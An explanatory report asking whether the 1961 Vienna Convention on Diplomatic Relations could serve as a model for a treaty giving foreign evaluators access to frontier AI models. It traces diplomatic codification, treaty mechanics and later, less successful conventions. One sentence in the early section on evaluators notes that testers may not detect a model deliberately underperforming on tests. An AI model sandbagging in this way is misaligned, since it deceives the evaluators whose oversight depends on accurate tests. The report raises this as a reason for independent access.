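# Could the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations be a model for a treaty on cross-border access to frontier AI models?

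## What is being compared, and why does it matter?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time. A few companies build them, the leading ones in the United States, and people all over the world use them. A government whose citizens use a model made abroad has no general right under international law to examine it. Its officials can open an account and type in questions, as any customer can. To do more, such as examine the model before it goes on sale, they have to ask the company, and the company's home government may object. The United Kingdom founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 to test such models, yet in November 2026 *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps. The European Union has such powers in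 its own law, but most governments depend on permission, which can be withdrawn. In June 2026, a US directive barred all foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models.

A treaty could make access more dependable, and the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations is an obvious precedent to try. In it, states codified rules about embassies and diplomats that had developed over centuries. The convention now has 193 parties, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's official record, *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*.

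### Frontier models and the people who want to examine them

There is no agreed test for what counts as "frontier". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to general-purpose models whose performance on a broad set of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the best. It uses capability rather than computing power or money spent because capability bears more directly on risk. Under this definition, a model can stop being "frontier" without being changed, because rivals have overtaken it. This makes it a more awkward subject for a treaty than an embassy building.

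The developer is the company that trains the model and holds its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights, so outsiders can study those models without asking. The dispute over access is mostly about models whose weights are secret. For these models, "access" means both permission and the technical means to examine the model, and it ranges from sending questions to inspecting the weights and the developer's internal records.

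Three groups want access to frontier models, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a June 2026 commentary from the London defence and security think tank. Governments want to see and assess a model, sometimes before anyone else does. Independent testers want to check whether it is safe and secure. Cyber defenders want to find and fix vulnerabilities in their own systems before attackers find them. Defenders mainly want to use the model, so a treaty written for people who inspect models would not automatically help them.

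Two kinds of inspector, evaluators and auditors, are easy to confuse. An evaluator tests a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, such as the ability to break into a company network or help someone make a pathogen. Evaluators may be government bodies, such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), or independent organisations. An auditor is an independent organisation that uses non-public information to check a developer's claims and practices against a standard. For example, an auditor might check whether a company guards its weights in the way it has announced, or whether it used the amount of computing power in training that it reported. Both jobs can change what reaches the public. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-release tests by AISI and CAISI found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch.

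Testing only the product on sale can miss the riskiest system, which a developer may run only inside the company or offer with fewer safeguards to selected customers. Developers also withhold details of some dangers to avoid instructing criminals. And as systems grow more complicated, testers can learn less from the final answer about how the system reached it, or whether the model was deliberately underperforming. These are good reasons for wanting non-public information, though they do not settle how much of it any particular foreign government should get. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers do give outsiders access, they usually do so through one-off contracts whose terms others rarely see, and that they can influence the timing and scope of the work and what the assessor may publish.

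In this report, the host state is the state with legal power over a developer, usually because the company has its headquarters there. A requesting state is one that wants its evaluators to have access to a model developed elsewhere.

### How states make international law

A treaty is a written agreement between states, governed by international law and meant to bind them. International organisations can also conclude treaties, but companies cannot. A document's title matters little. The United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that "convention" usually means a formal treaty open to many states, whereas governments often choose "declaration" because they do not intend to create obligations.

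A state normally becomes bound by a treaty in two steps. It first signs, which signals that it intends to continue the process and obliges it not to defeat the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It then consents to be bound by ratifying, after the government has had time to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. A state that did not sign can join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The treaty's text sets a condition for entry into force, commonly a fixed number of ratifications. Once that condition is met, the treaty starts to bind the states that have consented.

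The Vienna Convention needed the consent of 22 states to enter into force, which it did on 24 April 1964. The United States signed in June 1961 but did not ratify until November 1972, so the Convention was in force for more than eight years without it. An access treaty could likewise enter into force without binding the country where the leading developers are. Drafters can guard against this by requiring the consent of a particular category of states as well as a minimum number, but this gives those states a veto over when the treaty takes effect.

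States can also join a treaty with reservations, which exclude or change the effect of particular provisions for them, provided that this does not defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Bahrain, for instance, joined the Vienna Convention but reserved the right to open a diplomatic bag if it had serious grounds to think the bag held goods whose import or export its law prohibits. Australia replied that it did not regard the reservation as valid. A reservation can make the rest of a treaty acceptable to a state that is wary of one demanding clause, but too many reservations would bring back the unevenness that the treaty was supposed to remove.

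Much international law exists without any treaty. Customary international law consists of rules that bind states because states generally follow them and believe they are legally required to. Both the practice and the belief are necessary. The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) require the practice to be widespread, representative and consistent, and they distinguish acceptance as law from mere habit. Governments roll out a red carpet for a visiting president, for example, out of courtesy and not because they think the law requires it. The practice need not last a minimum number of years, so custom can develop even around a new technology. But it must be primarily the practice of states and, in some cases, of international organisations. Companies' conduct may help in interpreting state practice but cannot create custom,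 so contracts between AI developers and private testers would not on their own produce a rule of international law, however many there were.

Custom also made the long American delay in ratifying the Vienna Convention matter less than it might have, because states that had not yet ratified still had to respect the established rules on diplomats. By contrast, a treaty creating entirely new duties would not bind states that stayed out of it.

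Treaty drafting can be of two kinds, codification and progressive development. The United Nations set up the International Law Commission to do both, and the Commission's *About the Commission* reproduces the definitions in its statute. Codification means stating more precisely and systematically rules on which there is already extensive state practice, precedent and scholarly writing. Progressive development means preparing a treaty on a subject that the law does not yet regulate, or on which there is still too little state practice. Most projects mix the two, and the proportions matter because codifiers can ask governments to confirm what they already do, whereas progressive development means persuading them to accept something new.

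### What the Vienna Convention does

The Convention's 53 articles cover a diplomatic mission from the agreement to set it up until it closes. A sending state posts diplomats abroad, and a receiving state hosts them. The central protection is inviolability, meaning protection from entry, search, seizure or arrest by the receiving state. Police may not enter an embassy unless the head of mission consents, and officials may not seize its archives, open its diplomatic bag or arrest its diplomats. Local courts cannot try diplomats for crimes and can hear civil claims against them only in a few defined cases. Diplomats are also exempt from most local taxes. In return, they must obey local law, and the receiving state can declare any of them *persona non grata* (unwelcome), which obliges the sending state to withdraw them. The international lawyer Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*,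 a 2009 introductory note for the UN, identifies a single justification for all these privileges, which lawyers call functional necessity. Under this principle, the privileges go only as far as the efficient work of the mission requires.

### The comparison, and a mistaken premise

The strongest argument for the analogy is predictability. A diplomat posted to any of 193 parties can look up in one document how the local authorities must behave. People who test AI models have no equivalent. Under a Vienna-style access convention, a requesting state's evaluators would know what they could examine in any member country and when, and what they had to keep confidential. Developers would know in advance what they must show and to whom. RUSI, arguing for shared standards in general, makes the related point that without them each company bargains with governments alone, and a company already in trouble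 with its government has little leverage to refuse a demand. Companies would still face pressure under a common baseline, but they could cite it in response.

So far this is an argument for common terms, which is not quite the same as an argument for copying the 1961 Convention. The analogy often rests on the assumption that diplomats worked under separate agreements between pairs of countries until the Convention replaced them. If that were right, today's scattered access agreements would look like diplomatic law before 1961.

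*Codification of the International Law Relating to Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities* (1956), a background study the UN Secretariat prepared for the Convention's drafters, describes the existing rules as "essentially based on custom". The Secretariat cited Harvard Law School research that had found about a hundred bilateral treaties with articles on diplomatic agents. Latin American states were parties to about half of these, and states of the Near, Middle and Far East to the rest, nearly always with the United States or a European country as the other party. European states had hardly any such treaties with one another. They had exchanged permanent embassies for longest, and presumably saw no need to write down rules they already knew.

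The wording of the bilateral treaties supports this reading. Many promised immunities without defining them. A 1946 agreement between the United States and the Philippines granted each side's diplomats the privileges they had under "generally recognized international law". Other treaties promised whatever immunities the most favoured nation received. Such clauses work only if they can refer to rules outside the treaty. National statutes also relied on outside rules. In the UN Secretariat's view, the British Act of 1708 and the American Act of 1790 merely brought generally recognised international rules into domestic law.

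Higgins (1985), in *The Abuse of Diplomatic Privileges and Immunities*, wrote that the law on permanent missions was largely customary until the end of the 1950s and that the 1961 treaty largely confirmed it. According to Denza, the central rules had been stable for more than 200 years before the 1961 conference.

Diplomatic custom did leave some points unsettled. States agreed that an ambassador's person and residence were inviolable, but they differed, sometimes persistently, over how much immunity a secretary or translator should have, whether a diplomat could be sued over private business, which taxes a mission had to pay, and what protection was due to an employee who was a citizen of the receiving state. The drafters had to choose a common rule on those points, but they were completing a body of custom that already existed.

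### Three tests

The first question this history raises about an access treaty is whether there is a practice to codify. States would have to be giving foreign evaluators broadly similar access, and doing so because they believed they were obliged to. A large number of agreements would not be enough on its own. If states are not doing this, a treaty is still possible, but it would be almost entirely progressive development, and the speed and breadth of agreement on diplomats would be a poor guide to its chances.

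The second is matching interests. Every country that receives embassies also sends them, so a government that mistreats foreign diplomats puts its own at risk. Higgins thought this reciprocity made the benefits of compliance more visible in diplomatic law than in almost any other area of international law. Denza adds that the 1961 conference had no general conflict of interest between opposing groups of states. With frontier models, it is unclear what a host state would lose by refusing access, since most requesting states have no frontier developer of their own whose models they could withhold in return.

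The third test is whether states can deliver what they promise. A receiving state keeps most of its promises to diplomats by restraining its own police, courts and customs officers, and its police also carry out the main positive duty, protecting the embassy. An access treaty would oblige a host state to secure access to a private company that may not want visitors, and to let foreigners near technology that the state itself may regard as a security asset. A failure on this point would be harder to repair than a lack of custom. States can agree on a new rule if they want it enough, but a government that has neither the legal power nor the will to make a developer grant access cannot keep its promise.

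## How did diplomatic custom become one treaty?

The Vienna Convention drew on centuries of diplomatic practice. Even so, it took effect fifteen years after the International Law Commission chose the subject in 1949, and delegates at the 1961 conference nearly failed to agree on one important article.

### Envoys, ambassadors and the quarrel over rank

The protection of envoys is older than the embassy. Denza finds it among all peoples who wanted to deal with one another by means other than conquest. Two sides could not agree even a truce until both accepted, at first for religious reasons, that a herald could come and go unharmed. The ancient Greek cities and the states of ancient India followed this rule. It mattered less under the Roman and Byzantine empires, whose rulers meant to subdue their neighbours and had less need to negotiate.

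Diplomacy in the modern sense revived with the Renaissance. During the religious conflicts of the sixteenth century, European rulers accepted that they could not put a foreign ambassador on trial, even one they suspected of conspiring against them. By the Congress of Westphalia in 1648, sovereigns ordinarily dealt with each other through permanent missions. Over the next hundred years, detailed rules emerged on lawsuits, embassy buildings, ambassadors' families and staff, customs duties and taxes. The jurists Grotius in 1625, Bynkershoek in 1721 and Vattel in 1758 described them at length. By 1760, a foreign ministry could look up most of the rules in scholars' books rather than in a treaty.

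Custom had failed to settle how ambassadors ranked. Precedence gave an ambassador direct access to the sovereign as well as the better seat, and disputes over it were frequent and bitter. The Congress of Vienna dealt with them in a short Regulation of 19 March 1815, which the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Diplomatic Intercourse and Immunities with commentaries* (1958) reprint. The eight signatories were Austria, Spain, France, Great Britain, Portugal, Prussia, Russia and Sweden. They divided heads of mission into three classes and ranked them within each class by the date of the official notice of their arrival. Family ties or alliances between courts no longer gave an ambassador extra rank.

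The new rule used dates, which anyone could check, and no sovereign lost face by it. The Commission kept it in 1958 with small changes. *La codificación del derecho diplomático* (Sáenz de Santa María Gómez-Mampaso, 2016) treats the Congress as the real starting point for the codification of international law, partly because it established the practice of all parties signing a single document. But the Regulation covered only the one topic where custom was causing trouble, and governments left the rest of diplomatic law unchanged.

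### A century of drafts

States left diplomatic law alone for more than a hundred years, while scholars drafted codes of international law on their own initiative. Sáenz de Santa María Gómez-Mampaso lists private projects from 1868 onwards by Bluntschli, Fiore, Pessoa and others, along with texts by learned societies in Europe, Japan and the Americas. In 1924 the League of Nations decided to set up a committee of seventeen experts to find subjects mature enough for an international agreement. The League's Assembly eventually sent three subjects to a codification conference: nationality, territorial waters and the responsibility of states for certain kinds of damage. It did not send diplomatic law, although that subject was mature.

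The states of the Pan-American Union signed their own convention on diplomatic officers at Havana on 20 February 1928. It was the first treaty among a group of states to codify the immunities and privileges of diplomats. Denza judges that neither its terminology nor its rules reflected current practice well. A draft convention published by Harvard Research in International Law in 1932 had more influence, although it was a private text and bound nobody, probably because it described what states did more accurately.

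### Fifteen years at the United Nations

The International Law Commission chose "diplomatic intercourse and immunities" as a topic at its first session, in 1949, but gave it no priority. In 1952 Yugoslavia, which had broken with Moscow four years earlier, proposed moving it up the list, and on 5 December the General Assembly asked the Commission to do so. In 1954 the Commission appointed Sandström of Sweden as special rapporteur, the member who prepares the drafts. It had no time for the subject until 1957, which it attributes mainly to its work on the law of the sea.

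The Commission adopted a first draft in 1957 and sent it to governments. By 16 May 1958, twenty-one had replied, including the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, Cambodia, Jordan and Pakistan. Most governments did not reply. Some of the replies were almost bland. According to the United Nations summary, Belgium found the draft on the whole consistent with its own practice, and Luxembourg approved of it on the whole. That summer the Commission revised the text into 45 articles and recommended that states turn them into a convention.

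In December 1958 the General Assembly put off its decision for a year. It then called a conference, which met in Vienna from 2 March to 14 April 1961 with delegates from 81 states. The delegates also had the Havana convention and a report on diplomats' privileges by a committee of Asian and African lawyers to consult. They first went through the draft in a Committee of the Whole, which included every participating state, and then voted on it again in plenary meetings. They signed the final texts on 18 April.

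| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Topic chosen, no priority | 1949 to December 1952 | about three and a half years |
| Assembly's request to choice of rapporteur | December 1952 to 1954 | about a year and a half |
| Choice of rapporteur to first draft | 1954 to 1957 | three years |
| Comments and final draft | 1957 to mid-1958 | one year |
| Decision to hold a conference | mid-1958 to December 1959 | about seventeen months |
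| Preparation of the conference | December 1959 to March 1961 | about fifteen months |
| Conference | 2 March to 14 April 1961 | six weeks |
| Signature to entry into force | 18 April 1961 to 24 April 1964 | three years |

Disagreement about diplomats accounts for little of this time. The Commission discussed the draft at two of its annual sessions, and the conference took six weeks. For most of the remaining time, the subject was waiting to be taken up. If a treaty on frontier models took as long, starting in 2027, it would enter into force in 2042. Even if it had from the start the priority that diplomatic law gained only in December 1952, it would take until 2038.

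The Convention needed 22 ratifications or accessions to enter into force. Pakistan ratified first, on 29 March 1962, the day it signed. The Soviet Union became the twenty-second state to ratify or accede on 25 March 1964, and the treaty entered into force thirty days later. Judging by the dates in the Dutch government's treaty database, the Soviet Union was the only permanent member of the Security Council among the first 22. Britain ratified in September 1964, France in 1970 and the United States in 1972, and the People's Republic of China acceded in 1975. Nine of the first 22 states had become independent in 1957 or later, including Ghana, Niger and Jamaica.

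### What the drafters inherited and what they had to invent

In its commentary, the Commission said openly how firmly established each rule was. It called the tax exemption for fees that embassies charge, such as visa fees, a universally accepted rule. It found no dispute that every diplomat on a mission's staff had the same immunities as the head of mission. The exemption from customs duty on a diplomat's own belongings was less certain. States generally did not charge the duty, but many lawyers regarded this as courtesy. The Commission decided that the practice was now so general that it ought to count as law. Codifiers can thus turn a customary courtesy into an obligation, provided that nearly all states already practise it.

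On other points the Commission had no settled custom to work from. Embassies had grown, and some receiving states wanted to cap their size. Critics objected that existing law gave receiving states no such right. The Commission replied that the law did not cover the question because the problem was new, and it allowed a receiving state to refuse a mission larger than was "reasonable and normal". This was progressive development, and it was later disputed. When the Byelorussian Soviet Socialist Republic ratified in 1964, it entered a reservation that the two states must settle any difference over size by agreement. Britain, West Germany, Canada and many others did not accept that the reservation had any effect.

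Practice was also unclear about diplomats travelling through a third country and diplomats who were citizens of the receiving state. The Commission compromised in both cases. It gave diplomats in transit inviolability and any other immunities the journey required. It gave diplomats who were citizens of the receiving state inviolability and immunity for official acts, and let that state decide whether to grant more.

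The Commission also had to fix the moment when an ambassador formally takes up the post, because rank depends on it. Six governments wanted the moment to be when the ambassador gives notice of arrival and hands over a copy of the credentials. Nine preferred the later ceremony at which the ambassador presents the originals. The Commission let each receiving state choose, provided it applied the same practice to every mission. An access treaty could do the same where countries' procedures differ and none is clearly better.

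The Commission said that where practice gave no clear answer, it was guided mainly by functional necessity, the principle that justifies diplomatic privileges.

### The case for leaving custom alone

In 1958, some governments doubted that there should be a treaty at all. According to the International Law Commission's *Diplomatic intercourse and immunities*, a summary of its work on the topic, they argued in the General Assembly's legal committee that custom and usage already governed the matter adequately and that a convention would make the rules rigid. They said strict treaty rules might even leave diplomats with fewer privileges than they enjoyed in practice. They preferred a restatement of current usage, which would set out the rules in writing without binding anyone as a treaty would.

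Kai Bruns's thesis, *Britain and the negotiation of the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, found a similar preference in the Commission's British member, who would rather have codified the rules in a General Assembly resolution. The critics turned out to be partly right. Bruns concludes that, compared with traditional British practice, the Convention reduced diplomats' immunities, which protect them from courts and police, but increased privileges such as tax relief. The rule on the diplomatic bag, described below, is also more rigid than the custom it replaced.

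The majority nevertheless wanted a convention and disagreed only about whether the legal committee or a special conference should prepare it. The summary does not give their reasons, but the Commission's commentary suggests one. A restatement can only report what states do, and on some questions their practice differed. The Commission had faced this problem over junior embassy staff. It could set a minimum and leave the rest to bilateral agreements, or it could set one rule for all states. Most members chose one rule and called it a progressive step. A restatement of existing practice would have left the disagreement unresolved.

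Decolonisation may have been another reason. States that became independent in the late 1950s and early 1960s had played no part in forming the old customs, but they could negotiate a convention, or at least decide whether to join it. Their prominence among the first 22 parties fits this explanation but does not prove it. Under the Convention's preamble, custom still governs questions that the text does not expressly regulate, which partly answers the rigidity objection.

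Companies and governments could make the same objection to a treaty on frontier models, and it would be stronger there. The old rules on ambassadors changed slowly, so drafters ran little risk of writing the wrong ones into a treaty. Methods of testing AI models change much faster. On the other hand, the critics of 1958 could point to a body of custom that would go on working if the treaty failed.

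### The wireless transmitter

In Denza's judgement, the most controversial issue at Vienna was probably whether an embassy had the right to install and use its own radio transmitter. Nobody disputed that a mission could communicate secretly with its government. The rule that couriers and their dispatches were inviolable was so well established that states broke it only covertly, and denied it if discovered. Transmitters carried messages faster than couriers, but in 1961 only states with advanced technology operated them, so a right granted to every mission would in practice have benefited only a few.

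The Commission had leaned towards those few. Its 1958 draft allowed a mission to use "all appropriate means" of communication, and named couriers and codes but not radio. According to the commentary, a mission that wanted a transmitter would have to ask the receiving state for special permission, as the telecommunications conventions required. However, the receiving state must not refuse as long as the mission observed the regulations that applied to all users, which made the permission close to a right.

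States without transmitters worried that an embassy might use its transmitter to broadcast propaganda to the local population, or might break international telecommunications rules. The receiving state would have no way to check for violations, because its officials could not enter the building. A government can license and inspect an ordinary radio station, but it can do neither with an embassy's transmitter unless the embassy agrees. The inviolability of embassies, which everyone accepted, therefore made states more reluctant to allow transmitters in them.

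The Committee of the Whole returned to the article on communications at four meetings between 21 and 24 March, according to the United Nations timetable of the conference. Against the wishes of all the major states, it adopted an amendment requiring a mission that wanted to use a transmitter to obtain the receiving state's consent and to make "proper arrangements for its use" in accordance with local law and international regulations. The second requirement alarmed the owners of transmitters because it might have implied a right of inspection.

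The majority could have insisted, since every state had one vote. But the major states could then have stayed out of the treaty or entered reservations, and the rule would have bound mainly countries that had no transmitters. In plenary the two sides compromised. The amendment's supporters gave up the wording about arrangements but kept the rule, now in Article 27 of the Convention, that a mission may install and use a wireless transmitter only with the receiving state's consent.

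Compared with the Commission's version, the technologically advanced states lost something substantial, because a receiving state may now refuse without giving a reason. The other states lost the chance to supervise, since the Convention gives a government no right to see what it has agreed to once it has consented. Denza cites the episode as evidence that delegates preferred a text their parliaments could accept to winning by majority vote. That seems right, though a majority was also less useful than it looked, because nobody could make the losing side ratify.

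This was the dispute at the conference most like the one over frontier models, but the positions are reversed. In 1961 the technologically advanced states wanted something that the others could withhold because it concerned their own territory. With frontier models, the states without the technology are the ones asking for access. They might outvote the states that host the models, just as the majority prevailed in committee in 1961, but the models and the companies would still be on the host states' territory. The majority in 1961 also gave up the wording that pointed towards inspection, which is the kind of provision an access treaty would need most.

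### The diplomatic bag

Governments send documents and official equipment to and from their missions in a diplomatic bag, which may be a pouch, a sack or a crate. Under custom before 1961, a receiving state that suspected a bag could only challenge the courier. The sending state could then either take the bag back unopened or let officials from both countries supervise an inspection. This let the sending state protect its secrets while allowing the receiving state to keep a suspect bag out.

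The Commission argued at length over whether to preserve this option. In its commentary, it acknowledged that foreign ministries had sometimes allowed a bag to be opened, with someone from the mission present, when there were serious grounds for suspicion. But it stressed the "overriding importance" of the bag's inviolability and made no exception in the draft article. The receiving state may not open or detain the bag even if the sending state breaks its duty to use it only for diplomatic documents and articles for official use.

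At Vienna, several delegations tried to bring back some form of challenge. Despite numerous proposed amendments, the conference kept the Commission's rule, which became part of Article 27. The codifiers chose the stricter of the available rules over existing practice or a compromise, probably because any exception would have let a receiving state decide for itself when its suspicions were serious enough.

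Some governments never accepted the change. Bahrain's reservation about suspect bags drew objections from seventeen states. One of them, the Netherlands, rejected the reservation in 1984 but offered a reciprocal arrangement almost identical to the old custom. If there were serious grounds to suspect misuse, the receiving state could demand that the bag be opened in front of a representative of the mission, and if the sending state refused, the bag would be sent back. The Soviet Union had told Bahrain in 1972 that international practice recognised the bag's inviolability, disregarding the old procedure for challenging it.

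The developers of frontier models would probably recognise this dilemma, since they have confidential material to protect and outsiders have reason to worry about what they cannot see. Under the old procedure, the owner could choose between a supervised inspection and taking the suspect item away. That procedure may be a better starting point for an access treaty than the absolute rule that replaced it.

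### Secretaries, translators and security staff

The dispute over administrative and technical staff lasted longest. These employees, who include secretaries, translators and senior security staff, do not have diplomatic rank. Some states had given them the same immunities as diplomats, while others had protected them only for official acts. The Commission concluded that there was no uniform practice for anyone other than the diplomats themselves, and therefore no rule of international law to codify.

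One proposal in the Commission was to limit their immunity from the courts to acts performed in the course of their duties and leave everything else to the receiving state. The majority wanted to treat them the same as diplomats. It argued that the mission's work should be considered as a whole, not job by job, because an ambassador's secretary or an archivist may know as many secrets as a diplomat, and the receiving state has just as much reason to put pressure on them. It also argued that distinguishing between members of this group would be hard. The Commission adopted the majority's view in 1957. After reading the governments' comments, it voted again in 1958, with almost the same result.

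The conference did not follow it. Some delegations supported full equality, but others feared abuse, particularly of the customs privileges, since many more people could have imported goods duty-free. Delegates first agreed to limit the customs exemption for junior staff to what they imported when they took up their posts. Immunity was harder to settle, and for a time it looked as if they might not agree.

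The Committee of the Whole had taken up the article on 28 March. Delegates returned to it at all four plenary meetings on the last two days of the conference and settled it only on the final afternoon, shortly before they adopted the Convention. They accepted a British proposal that gave junior staff full immunity from criminal proceedings, but immunity in civil and administrative matters only for acts in the course of their duties. An embassy translator who causes a car accident on a day off can therefore be sued for damages but not prosecuted.

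The compromise fits the purpose of immunity fairly closely. A government can put far more pressure on an embassy secretary with an arrest than with a claim for a dented car. A treaty on AI access would face a similar question about the technicians and interpreters who accompany a foreign evaluator, since they might see as much confidential material as the evaluator does.

### Was success a foregone conclusion?

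The Vienna Convention now has 193 parties. Its central rules were already old when it was negotiated, and every state had an interest in them, so in hindsight the negotiators might seem to have had little left to do.

*On the Road to Vienna*, Bruns's chapter on the preparatory years, challenges the idea that successful codification was an obvious step and describes some fifteen years of intense negotiation. Members of the International Law Commission had to balance recording existing practice with developing it, and some states supported a less binding form. The chapter also credits the Commission with settling, before the conference, many issues that had caused friction between the Cold War blocs. Delegates in 1961 largely kept those settlements.

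The Cold War both hindered and helped codification. According to Bruns's thesis, its tensions made the subject a priority for the Commission, which took it up after a proposal from Yugoslavia. On this account, states wanted the rules in writing when they had become less confident that others would respect them.

The East–West conflict in Vienna was mostly over who was entitled to be there. The United Nations (1961) records of the conference show that delegates spent the afternoon of 12 April, two days before the conference ended, arguing about credentials. The credentials committee had declined to decide on Hungary's credentials. The Hungarian delegate accused the United States of reviving the cold war, and speakers from several countries protested that the government in Beijing, not the one in Taiwan, should represent China. The Soviet delegate, Tunkin, regretted having to take part in such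 a discussion on the day a man had first flown into space. But he said he would vote for the committee's report, with reservations, as did most of the other critics. Work on the text resumed the next morning.

Delegates also improved the treaty's chances by taking contentious matters out of it. The Commission had proposed that members of a mission and their families should not automatically acquire the receiving state's nationality under its law, for instance by being born there. Guatemala's delegate said this conflicted with the country's constitution. Switzerland's delegate pointed out that under the Swiss constitution a foreign woman who married a Swiss citizen became Swiss. Ecuador's delegate wanted to drop the article to avoid delaying ratification. The conference put the rule in an optional protocol, a separate agreement that states could join or ignore, and did the same with the compulsory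 settlement of disputes.

Even governments that had shaped the text were slow to join. Bruns's thesis *'A Hazardous Task'* (2017) describes Britain as a major actor in the negotiations, with one of the leading delegations in Vienna. Britain still could not prevent what it considered unfavourable limits on the freedom to appoint staff and the freedom of communication. The Treasury also faced a loss of revenue, and departments disagreed over whether diplomats could bring exported Scotch whisky back into the country free of tax. That dispute and the low priority of the necessary legislation delayed British ratification until 1964.

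Bruns's evidence is strongest on the agreement's form and timing. The states could have ended up with a resolution, a convention several years later, or a convention that left out junior staff. It is much harder to imagine them failing to agree that police may not arrest an ambassador. The delegates knew that if the conference failed, custom would protect ambassadors as well as it had before. Because that was the protection they cared about most, they could bargain hard over transmitters and translators.

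## Why did later treaties modelled on it do worse?

After the rules on embassies, the International Law Commission drafted rules for consuls, temporary envoys, delegations to international organisations, diplomatic couriers, and states sued in foreign courts. It followed much the same procedure each time and often reused its wording. Only the text on consuls did about as well as the 1961 Convention, which suggests that the procedure does not explain the Convention's success.

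| Text | Adopted | Ratifications required | Parties | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on Diplomatic Relations | 1961 | 22 | 193 | since April 1964 |
| Convention on Consular Relations | 1963 | 22 | about 180 | since March 1967 |
| Convention on Special Missions | 1969 | 22 | 40 | since June 1985 |
| Convention on the Representation of States | 1975 | 35 | fewer than 35 | no |
| Draft articles on the courier and bag | 1989, by the Commission only | – | – | never became a treaty |
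| Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities | 2004 | 30 | 25 | no |

The figure for special missions dates from May 2025 and comes from *1969 Convention on Special Missions*, a record kept by the Centre for International Law (CIL) in Singapore. The figure for the 2004 convention comes from the United Nations treaty register as of August 2025.

The votes on these treaties gave little sign that ratification would be a problem. In the General Assembly, 88 states voted for the special missions convention and none against. The 1975 conference adopted its text by 57 votes to one, with 15 abstentions, according to *The 1975 Vienna Convention on the Representation of States in Their Relations* (1976). The General Assembly adopted the 2004 convention without a vote (*Convention on jurisdictional immunities of States and their property*, 2004). Voting for a treaty commits a government to very little,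 whereas ratification gives the tax authorities and parliament a say.

### Consuls got less than ambassadors

Consuls issue passports and visas, promote trade and help their fellow citizens abroad. The Commission began work on rules for them in 1955 and finished its draft in 1961. According to the United Nations history of the conference, delegates from 95 states spent seven weeks in Vienna in the spring of 1963 turning the draft into a convention.

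Every state can both send and receive consuls, so states' interests matched as they had in 1961. But the drafters gave consuls weaker immunities than ambassadors. A court can order a consul's arrest for a grave crime, and consuls are immune from the local courts only for official acts. The consular convention also kept the old choice between opening a suspect bag under supervision and returning it, which the 1961 conference had abolished for diplomatic bags.

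Consular relations had also relied on bilateral treaties far more than diplomatic relations had. In that respect, consuls are a better match than diplomats for evaluators who work under separate agreements. The United States still has many bilateral consular treaties, some with countries outside the 1963 convention, and where a treaty and the convention both apply, the one that protects consuls better prevails, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Immunities Accorded to Foreign Diplomats, Consular Officers, and Employees of International Organizations*. An access treaty could likewise set a minimum and leave more generous agreements in place. However, the consular treaties were binding agreements between governments about a familiar office, which made them much easier to generalise from than evaluators' agreements.

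### Embassy rules for short visits

A special mission is a temporary mission that one state sends to represent it in another, with the other's consent, to deal with a specific question or carry out a specific task. For example, the economist John Maynard Keynes went on one in 1945 to negotiate an American loan for Britain. Young, in *The United Kingdom and the Negotiation of the 1969 New York Convention*, attributes the growth of special missions after the Second World War to jet travel, the rising number of independent states and technical problems that experts could handle better than embassy staff. An evaluator who flies in for two weeks to test a model is more like a member of a special mission than a resident ambassador.

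The delegates at Vienna in 1961 had cautioned against simply extending the embassy rules to special missions. The International Law Commission had sent them three short articles that did little more than list which embassy rules applied to such missions, according to *Special missions*, the Commission's history of the project. A subcommittee doubted that the articles covered the whole subject, and the conference sent them back for further study. In 1963 the Commission told its new special rapporteur, Bartoš of Yugoslavia, to start from the 1961 Convention but to bear in mind that special missions were a distinct institution.

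Bartoš looked for existing rules and found very few. *The Freedom And Justice Party & Ors* (2016), an English High Court judgment on the immunity of visiting officials, quotes his final report, which called the sources of law "scanty and unreliable". To fill the gap, some members of the Commission wanted to grant a mission only the privileges it strictly needed for its task, while others wanted every mission to have an embassy's privileges and anything else its task required. In 1967 the Commission decided to grant whatever privileges were essential, and then concluded that these were roughly the privileges embassies had.

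On paper, a visiting delegation got immunity from arrest and prosecution, partial immunity from civil claims, inviolable premises, tax and customs exemptions, and the use of a diplomatic bag. The drafters limited some of these privileges. The tax exemption ended with the mission, immunity did not cover every traffic accident, and a delegation was supposed to use its embassy's bag where it could. Even so, when the UN General Assembly's legal committee debated the final clauses in 1969, the Belgian delegate called the treaty "simply an extension" of the 1961 and 1963 conventions.

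British officials thought the privileges went well beyond functional necessity. An embassy occupies a known building for decades, whereas a delegation may spend three nights in a hotel, and governments were reluctant to treat hotel suites as inviolable. Denza, then a legal adviser at the Foreign Office, worried that "a group of wandering government officials" might enter Britain without anyone objecting and then claim all the entitlements. The head of the department that dealt with the Soviet Union expected communist states to use special missions as "a cloak for intelligence operations" and to gather unclassified but specialist information. The concern about specialist information would apply more strongly to evaluators, whose job is to gather it.

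Britain responded in 1968 by proposing to match privileges to the type of visit. Officials first planned three levels, with high protection for missions led by ministers or doing sensitive or dangerous work, less for routine technical and economic missions, and none for routine official visits. Britain's own staff at the UN asked when a mission became routine and what would happen if the two states disagreed about its level. Britain reduced the scheme to two levels, but other delegations still rejected it, partly because they had seen the text only weeks before the talks.

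In 1969 Britain and France instead succeeded in narrowing the definition of a special mission. The Council of Europe's members had agreed beforehand that a special mission should be diplomatic, as opposed to artistic, sporting or scientific. The final definition leaves out the word "diplomatic" but covers only missions that represent the state, and the Foreign Office was satisfied that this limited the convention to visitors who represented their state in the same way as an embassy. A scientist who comes to run tests on a model might not qualify.

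### Why so few states joined

The convention took more than fifteen years to gain 22 ratifications. Britain signed it in 1970 but never ratified it. Denza blames the drafters for taking too little account of the differences between permanent and special missions. France later said in a Council of Europe survey that the convention's very wide privileges were one reason why so few states had ratified it, and why France itself had decided not to join.

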